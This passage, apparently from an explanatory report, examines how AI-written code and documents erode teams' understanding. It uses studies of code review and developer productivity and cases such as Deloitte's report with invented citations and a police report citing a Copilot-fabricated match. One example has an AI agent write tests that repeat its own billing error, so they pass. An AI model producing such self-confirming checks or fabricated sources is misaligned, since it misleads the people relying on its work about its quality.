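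Meanwhile, the merge rate fell only slightly, and the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change declined a little. The merge rate shows that the extra work did not get stuck or rejected, but it is weak evidence of quality because the reviews that decide what gets merged had become lighter or automatic. The revert figures are better evidence, and He and colleagues interpret them as a sign that quality did not suddenly collapse. But developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault and traces it back. No one would have reverted Ana's function in June, and in August the team repaired it instead.

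The researchers could not see failures in production, undiscovered faults or how hard the code had become to change. They estimate that by April 2026, developers who adopted AI opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The records do not show whether the bugs were old or new. Merge and revert rates also do not measure how well anyone understood the code. These rates could stay flat in a team whose cognitive debt was growing, as long as the code worked and no one had to change the parts that no one could explain.

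The company encouraged AI use and placed no limit on spending, so its output probably rose more than it would at most firms. Review may also have changed less at other firms.

### Mixed results from other projects

Records from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer changes to, give mixed evidence on whether people neglect to review AI-written code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61 percent of agents' pull requests in popular projects, though they note that maintainers may inspect code without leaving a record. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Pull requests from contributors with little ownership of the code were merged faster and with less scrutiny than those from core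 members. This is bad for a team's understanding, because such contributors are probably the least able to explain how a change fits the rest of the system.

Other results suggest the opposite. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Zhong et al., 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. Agarwal and colleagues tracked agents' pull requests in public projects. The share that people merged without any human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, roughly the same share as for human-written code.

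Agarwal and colleagues also found that whether agents' code gets more independent review than human code can depend on how researchers count the person who ran the agent. If Ana reads what her agent wrote, counting her as a reviewer makes independent review look more common for agents' code than for human code, while counting her as an author checking her own work makes it look less common. The second count is more informative about shared understanding, because no one else learns about the code when Ana reads it.

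*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, reports a similar problem. Pull requests with traces of AI were less likely to receive a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a small number of prolific people may account for it. But human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those without traces of AI. This fits what He and colleagues saw at their company and suggests that the strain on review also reduces discussion of code that people wrote themselves.

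### A backlog of unread code

Unread code can pile up quickly. Suppose a team merges 10,000 lines a week but can read only 6,000 well enough to understand them. The backlog grows by 4,000 lines a week and reaches 104,000 after 26 weeks. To clear it, the team would have to read for more than 17 weeks without merging anything new.

These numbers are made up, but the amount of merged code is realistic. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average developer changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. For a team of four, that is an increase from about 4,800 lines a week to about 11,500. A team that could read 6,000 lines a week would have kept up in early 2025 and fallen well behind by April 2026. The reading speed is a guess, and real teams will differ widely.

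The calculation also assumes that both rates stay constant, that every merged line is new and remains in the system, and that people remember what they read. In practice, developers often rewrite or delete recent code, which shrinks the backlog, and forget code they once understood, which adds to it.

The least realistic assumption is that every line needs the same level of understanding. Much of the backlog might be tests, routine settings or a prototype that the team will soon discard. If no more than 60 percent of the merged lines need close reading, reading 6,000 lines a week is enough, provided the team picks the right ones. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) similarly argues that people can use AI heavily and have little cognitive debt if they check, explain and maintain what it produces, while a single critical component that no one understands can create a lot.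 Ana's function is only a few lines long, so it would add almost nothing to a backlog of 104,000 lines.

### When the people who understand it leave

A team that reads its code can still lose its understanding of it when people leave. The "bus factor" is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave part of a system with no one who understands it. Suppose each person has a 15 percent chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. If only one person understands a module (a self-contained part of the program), the team has a 15 percent chance of losing that understanding within the year. If three people understand it, all three would have to leave, and the chance of that is 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.3 percent.

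If a system has 20 modules and only one person understands each, the team would lose its understanding of about three modules a year on average. With three people per module, it would lose its understanding of one about every fifteen years, as long as it trained a replacement each time someone left.

The 15 percent is an assumption, and departures are often not independent. Layoffs and reorganisations can remove several colleagues at once, and people sometimes follow a friend to a new employer. If there is also a 5 percent chance each year that the company breaks up the whole team, the yearly risk of losing all three people who understand a module rises from 0.3 percent to just over 5 percent.

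A module's bus factor counts only the people who understand it, and a list of authors and reviewers may not show who they are. Ana's pull request names both her and Ben. The chance of losing everyone who understood the function within a year would be about 2 percent if both of them understood it and 15 percent if only Ana did. But neither could explain it, so its bus factor was zero from the day they merged it.

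## Why does it feel efficient, and why do the usual measures miss it?

AI-written code feels efficient because the person who asks for it saves time immediately, while the problems caused by not understanding it come later and often affect someone else. The usual measures of software work mostly record the early time savings. Teams calculate these measures from the code and records of changes, which don't show what people know.

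### How long the saving lasts

In the fault-finding experiment in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, participants took an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds to program an exercise by hand and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the chatbot. They then took 30 seconds longer to search for faults in the chatbot code. If every later search also took 30 seconds longer, it would take about 20 searches to cancel out the 10 minutes 10 seconds saved. Most short functions never need that many, so the chatbot was more efficient when judged on time alone.

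But participants also missed 20 percent of the faults in the chatbot code, compared with 11.5 percent in their own, a difference of 8.5 percentage points. If the code contains one fault and someone searches it once, using the chatbot still saves 9 minutes 40 seconds after the slower search. If a missed fault takes 114 minutes to fix later, the extra risk adds 0.085 × 114 minutes on average, or about 9 minutes 40 seconds, which cancels the saving. If the fix takes longer, using the chatbot loses time on average. With four faults in the code, as in the experiment, the break-even point falls to about 28 minutes per missed fault.

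A billing fault can easily take up more time than this. If 50 customers complain about a wrong charge and each complaint takes ten minutes to handle, the company spends 500 minutes. The developer might also have missed the fault in code she wrote by hand, so only 8.5 percent of that time, or about 42 minutes, is attributable to using the chatbot, which is still more than four times the remaining saving. In a prototype that the team will soon throw away, a missed fault may take no time to deal with, and the team keeps the whole ten minutes. Eleven of the participants said they were more comfortable leaving a task to AI when it was simple, less critical or easy to check.

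These sums are rough because Oertel and colleagues had not planned to compare programming times, and their estimate of the difference in search speed is imprecise. Both sides of the calculation also change in larger systems, where an AI may save hours on a bigger task, but whoever changes the code later must work out how it affects everything around it. Delay can shift the result either way. People forget code they wrote by hand, which reduces its advantage, but a fault that remains for months can spread as colleagues build on it, as happened with the number 30 in the billing example.

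### Who saves the time and who spends it

One of the participants who had checked the chatbot's code only superficially said, "That's a problem for my future self." In a team, the problem often falls to a colleague. Ana saves ten minutes on the day she asks for the billing function. Ben has to review code whose author cannot answer his questions, and whoever maintains the function next year has to find out why it uses 30. If the function fails, the people responding may have to work that out while customers wait.

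Ana's choice makes sense from her point of view. If she expects to change teams before anyone touches the function again, she gets all the benefit of the time saved and does almost none of the later work. Her manager also sees the benefit but not the later work, because the function adds to Ana's output this week, while next year's repair will be recorded as ordinary maintenance, probably under someone else's name.

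Anderson, Parker and Tan (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI*, describe a similar delay with technical debt. They interviewed software staff in several industries and built an economic model. In the model, AI raises performance briefly, but technical debt outweighs the gain in the long run unless teams deal with it routinely. The article gives neither the model's equations nor its assumptions, so readers cannot tell how much the result depends on them. The interviews are more informative about why the debt goes unnoticed. Developers admitted that they "sneak in" repairs to old code during maintenance because managers rarely approve time for them, so the repair work goes unrecorded.

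### Confidence in answers that people did not work out

People who accept an AI's answer can also feel more confident in it than people who work out their own. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on this in the context of cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Shaw and Nave distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone deliberately uses a tool for a bounded task, such as a calculator for a sum, and keeps thinking about the problem.

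The researchers used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles, 121 alone and 238 with the option to consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

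People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent of the puzzles for which it had the right answer and 31.5 percent of those for which it had the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when it was wrong they followed it about 80 percent of the time. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Those who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

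The chatbot still helped on average. It was right about half the time, which works out to people solving roughly 51 percent of the puzzles with it, slightly more than they solved alone. If people kept accepting its answers at the same rate, it would help them as long as it was right more than about 36 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. Someone who rarely checks a good AI model will usually get good results and see no reason to change, which is part of why the habit is hard to break.

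Deadlines did not make people more selective. In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71 percent of the puzzles when it was right and 12 percent when it was wrong. In the third, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in a group without payment or feedback. The experiment did not separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Programmers rarely get feedback so quickly on the assumptions in their code. Ana's function was in use for months before a customer complained about a $31 charge.

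These effects would probably not be the same size in programming. The researchers chose puzzles that mislead people, made the chatbot wrong about half the time, and gave people no way to test an answer, whereas a programmer can run the code.

An older term, automation bias, covers the mistakes people make when they rely too much on an automated aid. They may overlook a problem because the aid did not report it, or follow advice that is wrong. Ben makes the first kind of mistake if he misses a bug in Ana's function because an automated reviewer posted no warning, and the second if he accepts a faulty change that the reviewer recommends. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" for the broader case in which a person stops reasoning about the question altogether.

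Polished output may make both more likely. When people wrote all the code, clear names and helpful comments usually took some care, so a reviewer could treat tidiness as weak evidence that the author had thought about the problem. An AI model can produce equally tidy code even when the logic is wrong. In *Cognitive Surrender*, Osmani (2026) describes the resulting state among programmers as one where "there is nothing you feel is left to check". Shaw and Nave also expect people to surrender more readily to fluent, confident answers. The explanation is plausible and matches what practitioners report, but their experiments did not test it because they did not vary how polished the answers were.

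### Good scores for code that no one understands

Software teams commonly count merged changes, run tests, measure test coverage and score the quality of their code. Ana's billing function can do well on all four.

When Ben approves Ana's pull request, the count of merged changes goes up by one, whether he spent an hour on it or ten seconds. A test runs the code on a chosen case and compares the result with the answer the test's author expects. That seems more demanding, but the expected answer can also be wrong. Suppose the customer contract caps the monthly charge at $30, and Ana asks the agent that wrote the function to write its tests too.

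| Days used | Charge the test expects | Charge under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days in June | $10 | $10 |
| All 30 days of June | $30 | $30 |
| All 31 days of July | $31 | $30 |

All three tests pass. The July test passes because the agent calculated the expected charge with the same thirty-day rule it used in the function, so the test repeats the mistake. Someone in finance who started from the contract would have expected $30, and the function would have failed her test. Having a different AI model write the tests might not help if it relied on the same help page, which describes a month as thirty days. The expected charges have to come from a source that isn't based on the thirty-day rule.

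Test coverage is the share of the code that runs during the tests. The function is only a few lines long, so these tests could easily reach 100 percent, whatever charges they expected. Mutation testing is stricter. A tool makes small changes to the code and counts how many of them cause a test to fail. If the tool changed 30 to 31, the function would charge the correct $30 for July, and the July test would fail because it expects $31. The tool would count that failure as a success for the tests.

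Code-quality tools can reveal real problems by scanning for features such as overlong functions, repeated blocks and known security weaknesses. Anderson and colleagues cite an analysis by GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring software work, which found an eightfold increase in duplicated blocks of code between 2020 and 2024. But a short function with one wrong assumption has none of these features, so the tools can miss it. Storey argues that if a team has an AI write explanations of its system, the team can appear to understand the system when it doesn't, which makes the gap in understanding harder to notice.

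If the only person who understands a function leaves, the team loses that understanding, but its test coverage, quality score, test results and count of merged changes stay the same. In the fault-finding experiment, too, the chatbot code had passed the same tests as the hand-written code, although participants understood it less well. Measures of reliability, such as how often releases fail, can later reflect some of the consequences, but releases can fail for many other reasons.

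### Developers' impressions of their own speed

Developers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them are not a reliable substitute for these measures. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent confidence interval: 2 to 39 percent). Bowley (2026) notes in *METR’s developer productivity research* that the developers nevertheless thought AI had sped them up.

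The slowdown was measured with older AI tools, which have since changed a great deal. In a February update, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less for the 47 new ones (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both estimates are compatible with no effect.

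METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the trial also paid $50 an hour instead of the earlier $150. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI was likely to help most. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

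A re-analysis suggests that developers have some idea of where AI will help, even though those in the earlier trial misjudged its overall effect. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6 percent across all tasks and 12 percent on those that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially.

Bowley interprets the refusals as a sign that developers now rely on AI so much that they will not work without it. METR's evidence fits this, but being unwilling to work without AI is different from being unable to. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR timed tasks in both trials and did not test how well anyone understood the resulting code.

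### Much more code, a little more software

The gap between activity and results also appears in a much larger set of records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own, combined.

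| What the researchers counted | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | about 290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions packaged for use) | 30% |

A manager who judged output by lines of code would conclude that it had grown about seventeenfold, but releases rose by only 30 percent. The release figure leaves out agents that work on their own, because they cannot publish a release themselves. Even without those agents, commits rose by about 140 percent, far more than releases did.

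Demirer and colleagues attribute most of it to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review, test and launch what the AI writes, and extra code does little to replace this work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other. Suppose, for illustration, that code and human effort have equal weight in the standard formula for such calculations. Doubling the code without adding human effort would then raise the next stage's output by about 21 percent, and unlimited code would raise it by only about 26 percent.

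Some of the difference may come from how the researchers counted. Agents tend to write longer code, which increases the number of lines without adding anything for users, and a team may put more changes into each release. Releases also rose gradually after adoption, so 30 weeks may be too short to see the full effect. The averages also combine developers whose results differed widely. Among developers using agents that work alongside them, the least active quarter made 217 percent more commits and the most active quarter made 62 percent more. The smaller figure may be closer to what full-time programmers experience.

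Users have not obviously gained from the extra software either. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The researchers suggest that many of the additional apps may be poor, or that users may need time to find good ones, but they cannot tell which from their data. They also could not observe software that companies build for their own use.

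All of these explanations could be true even if developers understand their code as well as before. Lost understanding could be part of the bottleneck, since code that no one on the team can explain takes longer to test and finish. But releases may also lag because people take time to understand the code before users get it. In that case, a team that spent less time on this would release more software and understand less of it.

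## How do organisations come to rely on AI-written reports they cannot check?

Organisations usually come to depend on AI-written reports by passing them along. One person accepts a claim that an AI wrote, a manager approves the document, and colleagues copy the claim into their own work without looking for its source. This happened with Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government and with a police report about a football match in Birmingham. In both cases, people outside the organisation found errors that its own reviewers had missed.

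Errors can last longer in reports than in code because a report does not run. A faulty billing function eventually charges a customer the wrong amount, and the customer may complain. People find an error in a report only if they look up a source, repeat a calculation, or act on the claim and see what happens. Sometimes even acting on the claim does not reveal the error. If a report exaggerates the risks of a new market and the company stays out, no one learns how the company would have done there.

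### How a figure loses its source

In the market report described earlier, an AI model projected that a country's home battery market would grow by 12 percent a year. Suppose the model gave no source for that figure and the analyst who requested the draft did not ask for one.

She cuts the draft to a one-page summary that keeps the result, €281 million in three years, but drops the growth rate. A colleague puts €281 million on a slide for the board. The finance department assumes the company will win 5 percent of the market and budgets €14 million in sales. A year later, someone asks an AI model to update the market report from the company's own files. The model finds €281 million on the slide and a matching sales figure in the budget, and cites both.

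The new report now has two sources for the number, the slide and the budget, but both go back to the same unsupported sentence. A careful reader who compares them will find that they agree and may take this as confirmation. If growth is really 5 percent, the company's share will be only €11.6 million, so the budget is more than €2 million too high.

People copied figures like this long before AI, but a model can produce a precise number that no one has ever looked up.

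### Small error rates in long reports

Even a low error rate leaves most long reports with at least one mistake. Suppose a report makes 60 factual claims, and each has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 60 are right is 0.98 to the power of 60, or about 30 percent, so the chance of at least one error is about 70 percent.

A reviewer who checks only a few of a report's 60 claims will probably miss a single error. If she picks ten claims at random, she has about a 17 percent chance of including the wrong claim. She would have to check 54 to have a 90 percent chance. The table gives her chance of finding at least one error, assuming she recognises an error when she sees it.

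| Wrong claims among the 60 | Checks 10 | Checks 20 | Checks 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 43% | 71% | 88% |
| 6 | 68% | 92% | 99% |

Even if all ten claims turn out to be right, the chance of an error in the other 50 is about 64 percent, only slightly below the 70 percent she started with.

Real errors often come in clusters, which makes them easier to find with a spot check. A model that misreads one table may get a whole page wrong, and a tool that reformats a list of references may damage many of them at once. A reviewer can also do better than picking claims at random by starting with those the recommendation depends on. In the market report, that means checking the growth rate before the name of a trade magazine.

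### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises job seekers who do not meet the conditions for their welfare payments. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025.

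DEWR had agreed to let Deloitte use an AI model to analyse the system's code. In a letter that Australia's Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte said its team had also used AI at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. It called these "publishing related tasks". For the citations, the team gave the AI tools its source list and draft citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. They may have reviewed this work less closely because formatting is not supposed to change a document's content.

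The client also looked at the footnotes. Three days before delivery, a DEWR official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues", according to emails that DEWR (2025) released. Three links led to a "page not found" error, and several others contained a stray space. Checking the links was sensible, but it could not detect an invented book that had no link.

On 22 August, a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* contacted DEWR about a welfare academic's concerns with the report. Rishniw (2025), a deputy secretary at DEWR, forwarded the enquiry to Deloitte the same day. According to the journalist, the report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed. The report also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and used it to support principles for designing software, although the article was about welfare conditions.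 Five days later, the journalist asked about a quotation from the court case whose summary AI had shortened. Deloitte had attributed the quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's order, but the order had no such paragraphs and did not contain the quotation.

A later footnote-by-footnote check in DEWR's files has 45 entries for the first 44 footnotes of the final report, and 13 of those entries are marked as needing review. The checker could not find four of the sources. Most of the other problems were smaller, such as a wrong date, a misattributed committee report or two authors with their first names swapped. A spot check usually misses a single error, but a reviewer who had picked ten of these 45 entries at random would have had about a 98 percent chance of including at least one of the 13.

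Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed DEWR of the "nature and cause of the errors", but Rishniw replied that Deloitte had apologised for the citations without ever telling DEWR that AI had caused the errors. She also wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000. Deloitte delivered the report as a firm, and the names of the partners who signed its letters are blacked out in the released copies.

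Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a review of the whole report. The firm corrected the citations and the court summary, and said that its findings and recommendations had not changed. DEWR agreed, according to Accounting Times. They may be right, since the report also drew on interviews, internal documents and the system's code. But if Deloitte could remove a source without affecting the conclusion it was cited for, readers cannot tell from the footnotes what the conclusion is based on, and outsiders cannot see the interview records. DEWR published the corrected report in October 2025 and replaced it on 3 February 2026 with a further corrected version, according to the department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

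In a similar case in November 2025, The Independent, a news outlet in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, reported that a provincial health workforce plan cited research papers that did not exist. The province had paid Deloitte almost C$1.6 million for the plan. Deloitte's Canadian firm said it had used AI for a small number of citations and that it stood by the recommendations. Courts have also sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases.

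### The match that was never played

On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham decided that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match against Aston Villa the following month. The group, which advises the local council on safety at sports grounds, was following a recommendation from West Midlands Police. After public criticism, its chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing so that the group could reconsider. In the report for the group's meeting on 24 October, the police wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023, although the two clubs had not played each other.

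Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, described in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* how the sentence came to be approved. The silver commander, who was in charge of planning the police operation, prepared the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it. Some of the material had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer responsible for intelligence on the match did not help prepare the report. Someone at the force told Cooke's inspectors that the West Ham match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

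The invented match cannot have caused the ban, which came before this report. But other AI-generated information reached the group earlier. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the UK parliament's Home Affairs Committee, traced some of it to a police letter of 10 October about disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. Senior officers later repeated inaccurate AI-generated claims at a meeting of the group and in evidence to the committee. An officer also told Cooke that the force had based its main messages to the media on the written report.

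One figure changed as it moved between documents, as the growth rate did in the invented market report. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 officers in Amsterdam. The police letter of 10 October gave 2,000, and the report of 24 October gave 5,000. The Dutch commanders said they had mentioned 5,000 when talking about a match in Paris. Neither Cooke nor the committee attributes this error to AI, and the chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the number a "professional assumption". No one could establish exactly what the Dutch police had said, because the meeting was not recorded and the West Midlands officer had thrown away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

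Several people outside the force could have challenged the evidence. The committee found that the safety group did not challenge it enough, even though the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, told the committee in December that he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence. At the same session, he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted the intelligence.

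Doubts became public in November, when *The Sunday Times* reported that the Dutch police did not recognise parts of the account. On 1 December, Guildford, the head of the force, told the committee that the West Ham match had come from "social media scraping". On 6 January he blamed a Google search and said that the force did not use AI. Six days later, more than eleven weeks after the force's report, he wrote to correct this and named Copilot as the source. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, because no one had told him about Copilot, although others in the force knew by 6 January.

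AI was only partly to blame. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and connected only the invented match to Copilot. He concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs, had influenced the force's assessment of the fans. A false claim from Copilot is harder to notice when it fits what the reader expects. The ban also kept the assessment from being tested, because nobody could see how the visiting fans would have behaved at the match.

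The committee saw evidence that no one had authorised this use of Copilot. The JC, a Jewish newspaper, reported on minutes, apparently from before the match, in which an officer said the force already had a written policy on who could use Copilot and for what. Guildford retired in January, and The JC reported that his acting successor stopped the use of Copilot "until further notice".

In August 2026, the IOPC (2026), the independent body that investigates police conduct in England and Wales, said it was investigating Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member found inaccurate information through AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The allegations may not lead to disciplinary proceedings. The police inspectorate's final report in September recommended that chief constables introduce robust quality checks on AI-assisted intelligence.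 It also recommended guidance telling safety group members to declare their use of AI and have a person verify the results, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

### Police reports drafted from body-camera recordings

Axon, an American company that makes police body cameras, launched Draft One in 2024. The software uses AI to turn the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report of an incident. The officer edits the draft, fills in missing details and signs it. Unlike the readers of Deloitte's report, the officer was at the scene and can compare the text with her memory and the recording.

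Errors can still get past the officer who signs an AI-written report. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police not to send it such reports. The office described one that was otherwise excellent but mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. An officer who signed a report like that would be vouching for a statement she could have known was wrong.

It is harder to work out who wrote what in a report when the AI's first draft is not kept. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in *Axon’s Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025) that Axon's software did not keep that draft. An Axon product manager had said this was by design, to avoid creating more "disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors.

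Suppose the final report states that a suspect threatened the officer, but the recording is unclear. The officer may have remembered the threat and added it, or the AI may have misheard a word and the officer left the sentence in. A defence lawyer would want to know which happened, because only the first is a witness's memory. A saved first draft could at least show whether the sentence was there before the officer began editing.

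California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, requires police departments that use AI to write a report to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the official report. They must also record who used the AI and which audio or video it drew on. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign a statement that she has reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The law preserves evidence of how the report was written, but it cannot ensure that the officer reads the draft carefully before she signs.

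Police forces in Britain were told in August 2026 to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) links the pause to concerns about accuracy and about where information comes from. It also reports that a detective in Derbyshire is under criminal investigation over allegations that an AI chatbot produced paperwork intended to influence charging decisions. In the same month, the College of Policing released an online course on using Copilot (*National training for responsible use of generative AI*, 2026).

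### Spreadsheets and data analyses

A spreadsheet can produce a number from a wrong formula as easily as from a right one. If an AI model builds a sales forecast for the home battery market and the total leaves out the last row, the cell still shows a plausible amount in euros, so a manager who reads only the total has no reason to suspect a mistake.

People made such mistakes without AI, and a famous one shows how hard they can be for outsiders to find. In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth averaged −0.1 percent in countries with very high public debt. Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin obtained their spreadsheet and found that one formula left out five countries. In *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2013), they recalculated the average as 2.2 percent. The formula explained only a small part of the change. Most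 of it came from which data Reinhart and Rogoff had included and how they had weighted each country, which a check of the formulas alone would have missed.

Choices made in analysing data can change a result even when no one makes a mistake. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same records and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. An AI model analysing data also has to choose which records to drop and what to adjust for. If the team cannot say what the model chose, they cannot say whether another reasonable choice would have reversed the conclusion. Rerunning the code and getting the same number shows only that the calculation is repeatable.

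Test scores give a rough idea of how often AI models get spreadsheet tasks wrong. In September 2025, Microsoft reported that its AI agent for Excel had completed 57.2 percent of the tasks in SpreadsheetBench, a set of problems from online Excel forums, compared with 71.3 percent for people. This is a vendor's figure from a year ago, and newer models probably do better. It also does not measure how many errors remain in the spreadsheets companies use, where someone may have corrected the AI's work or trusted it without checking.

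### How well people know the text that AI writes for them

People can put their names to AI-written text without knowing much of what it says. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) assigned 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with access to a search engine, or with no tools, with 18 people in each group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups. The difference shrank in later sessions, perhaps because people had learned to expect the question.

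Only 18 participants returned for the fourth session, in which Kosmyna and colleagues asked former ChatGPT users to write without it and people who had written without tools to use it. One of the nine former ChatGPT users could quote their new essay correctly, compared with seven of the nine who used ChatGPT for the first time. Brain recordings showed weaker connections between regions in the ChatGPT group, which the researchers interpreted as lower mental engagement.

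The study attracted a lot of attention despite its small size. In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues criticised the sample size, the analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in the reported results, and a lack of detail that makes the work hard to reproduce. The fourth session had nine people in each group, too few to support strong conclusions about lasting effects. The quotation results are easier to interpret, but they measure memory rather than understanding.

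In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs mainly involve handling information, and collected 936 examples of how they used AI. Respondents who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about the task, while those who had more confidence in their own abilities reported more. They also said their work had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving problems to adapting the AI's answers to their needs.

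The survey relies on people's own accounts of their thinking, and it cannot show that trusting AI causes them to think less. Workers may trust AI most on easy tasks, which need little thought anyway. Microsoft also sells AI tools, though this result does not make them look good. Some respondents said they had no time to check the AI's work or did not know enough about the subject to judge it. This lack of knowledge is hard to avoid, because people often ask AI for a report when no one on the team knows the subject.

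## What happens when software that no one understands fails?

When software that no one understands fails, the team has to learn how it works while customers wait. Research on how programmers find faults suggests that repairs are slower and wrong fixes more likely when the team doesn't understand the code. The best-known outages linked to AI are weaker evidence, because the companies have published little about how their engineers found and fixed the faults.

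### From the alarm to the repair

In the billing example, an agent changed the charging function to use the actual number of days in the month, but the refund function still used 30. Suppose the change went live on 1 September. Each night, another program pays refunds to customers who cancelled that day. As a safeguard, it stops if a customer's charge and refund don't add up to the $30 they paid.

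September has 30 days, so the two functions agree all month. On 1 October, 40 customers cancel after one day's use. The charging function now charges each of them 1/31 of $30, or $0.97, and the refund function returns $29.00. The total is $29.97, so the program stops and no one gets a refund.

The team notices within minutes because someone once knew that the two amounts had to match and wrote code to check that they did. Without that check, the team might not notice the three missing cents per customer until it prepares the annual accounts.

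Finding the fault takes longer when no one understands the software. Chen, on call that night, sees that the refund program has stopped, but no one has changed it since spring. She checks that week's changes to other code and finds nothing relevant, because the change that matters is a month old. A colleague who knew that several functions depended on the length of a month might have suspected that change at once, since the failure began on the first day of a 31-day month.

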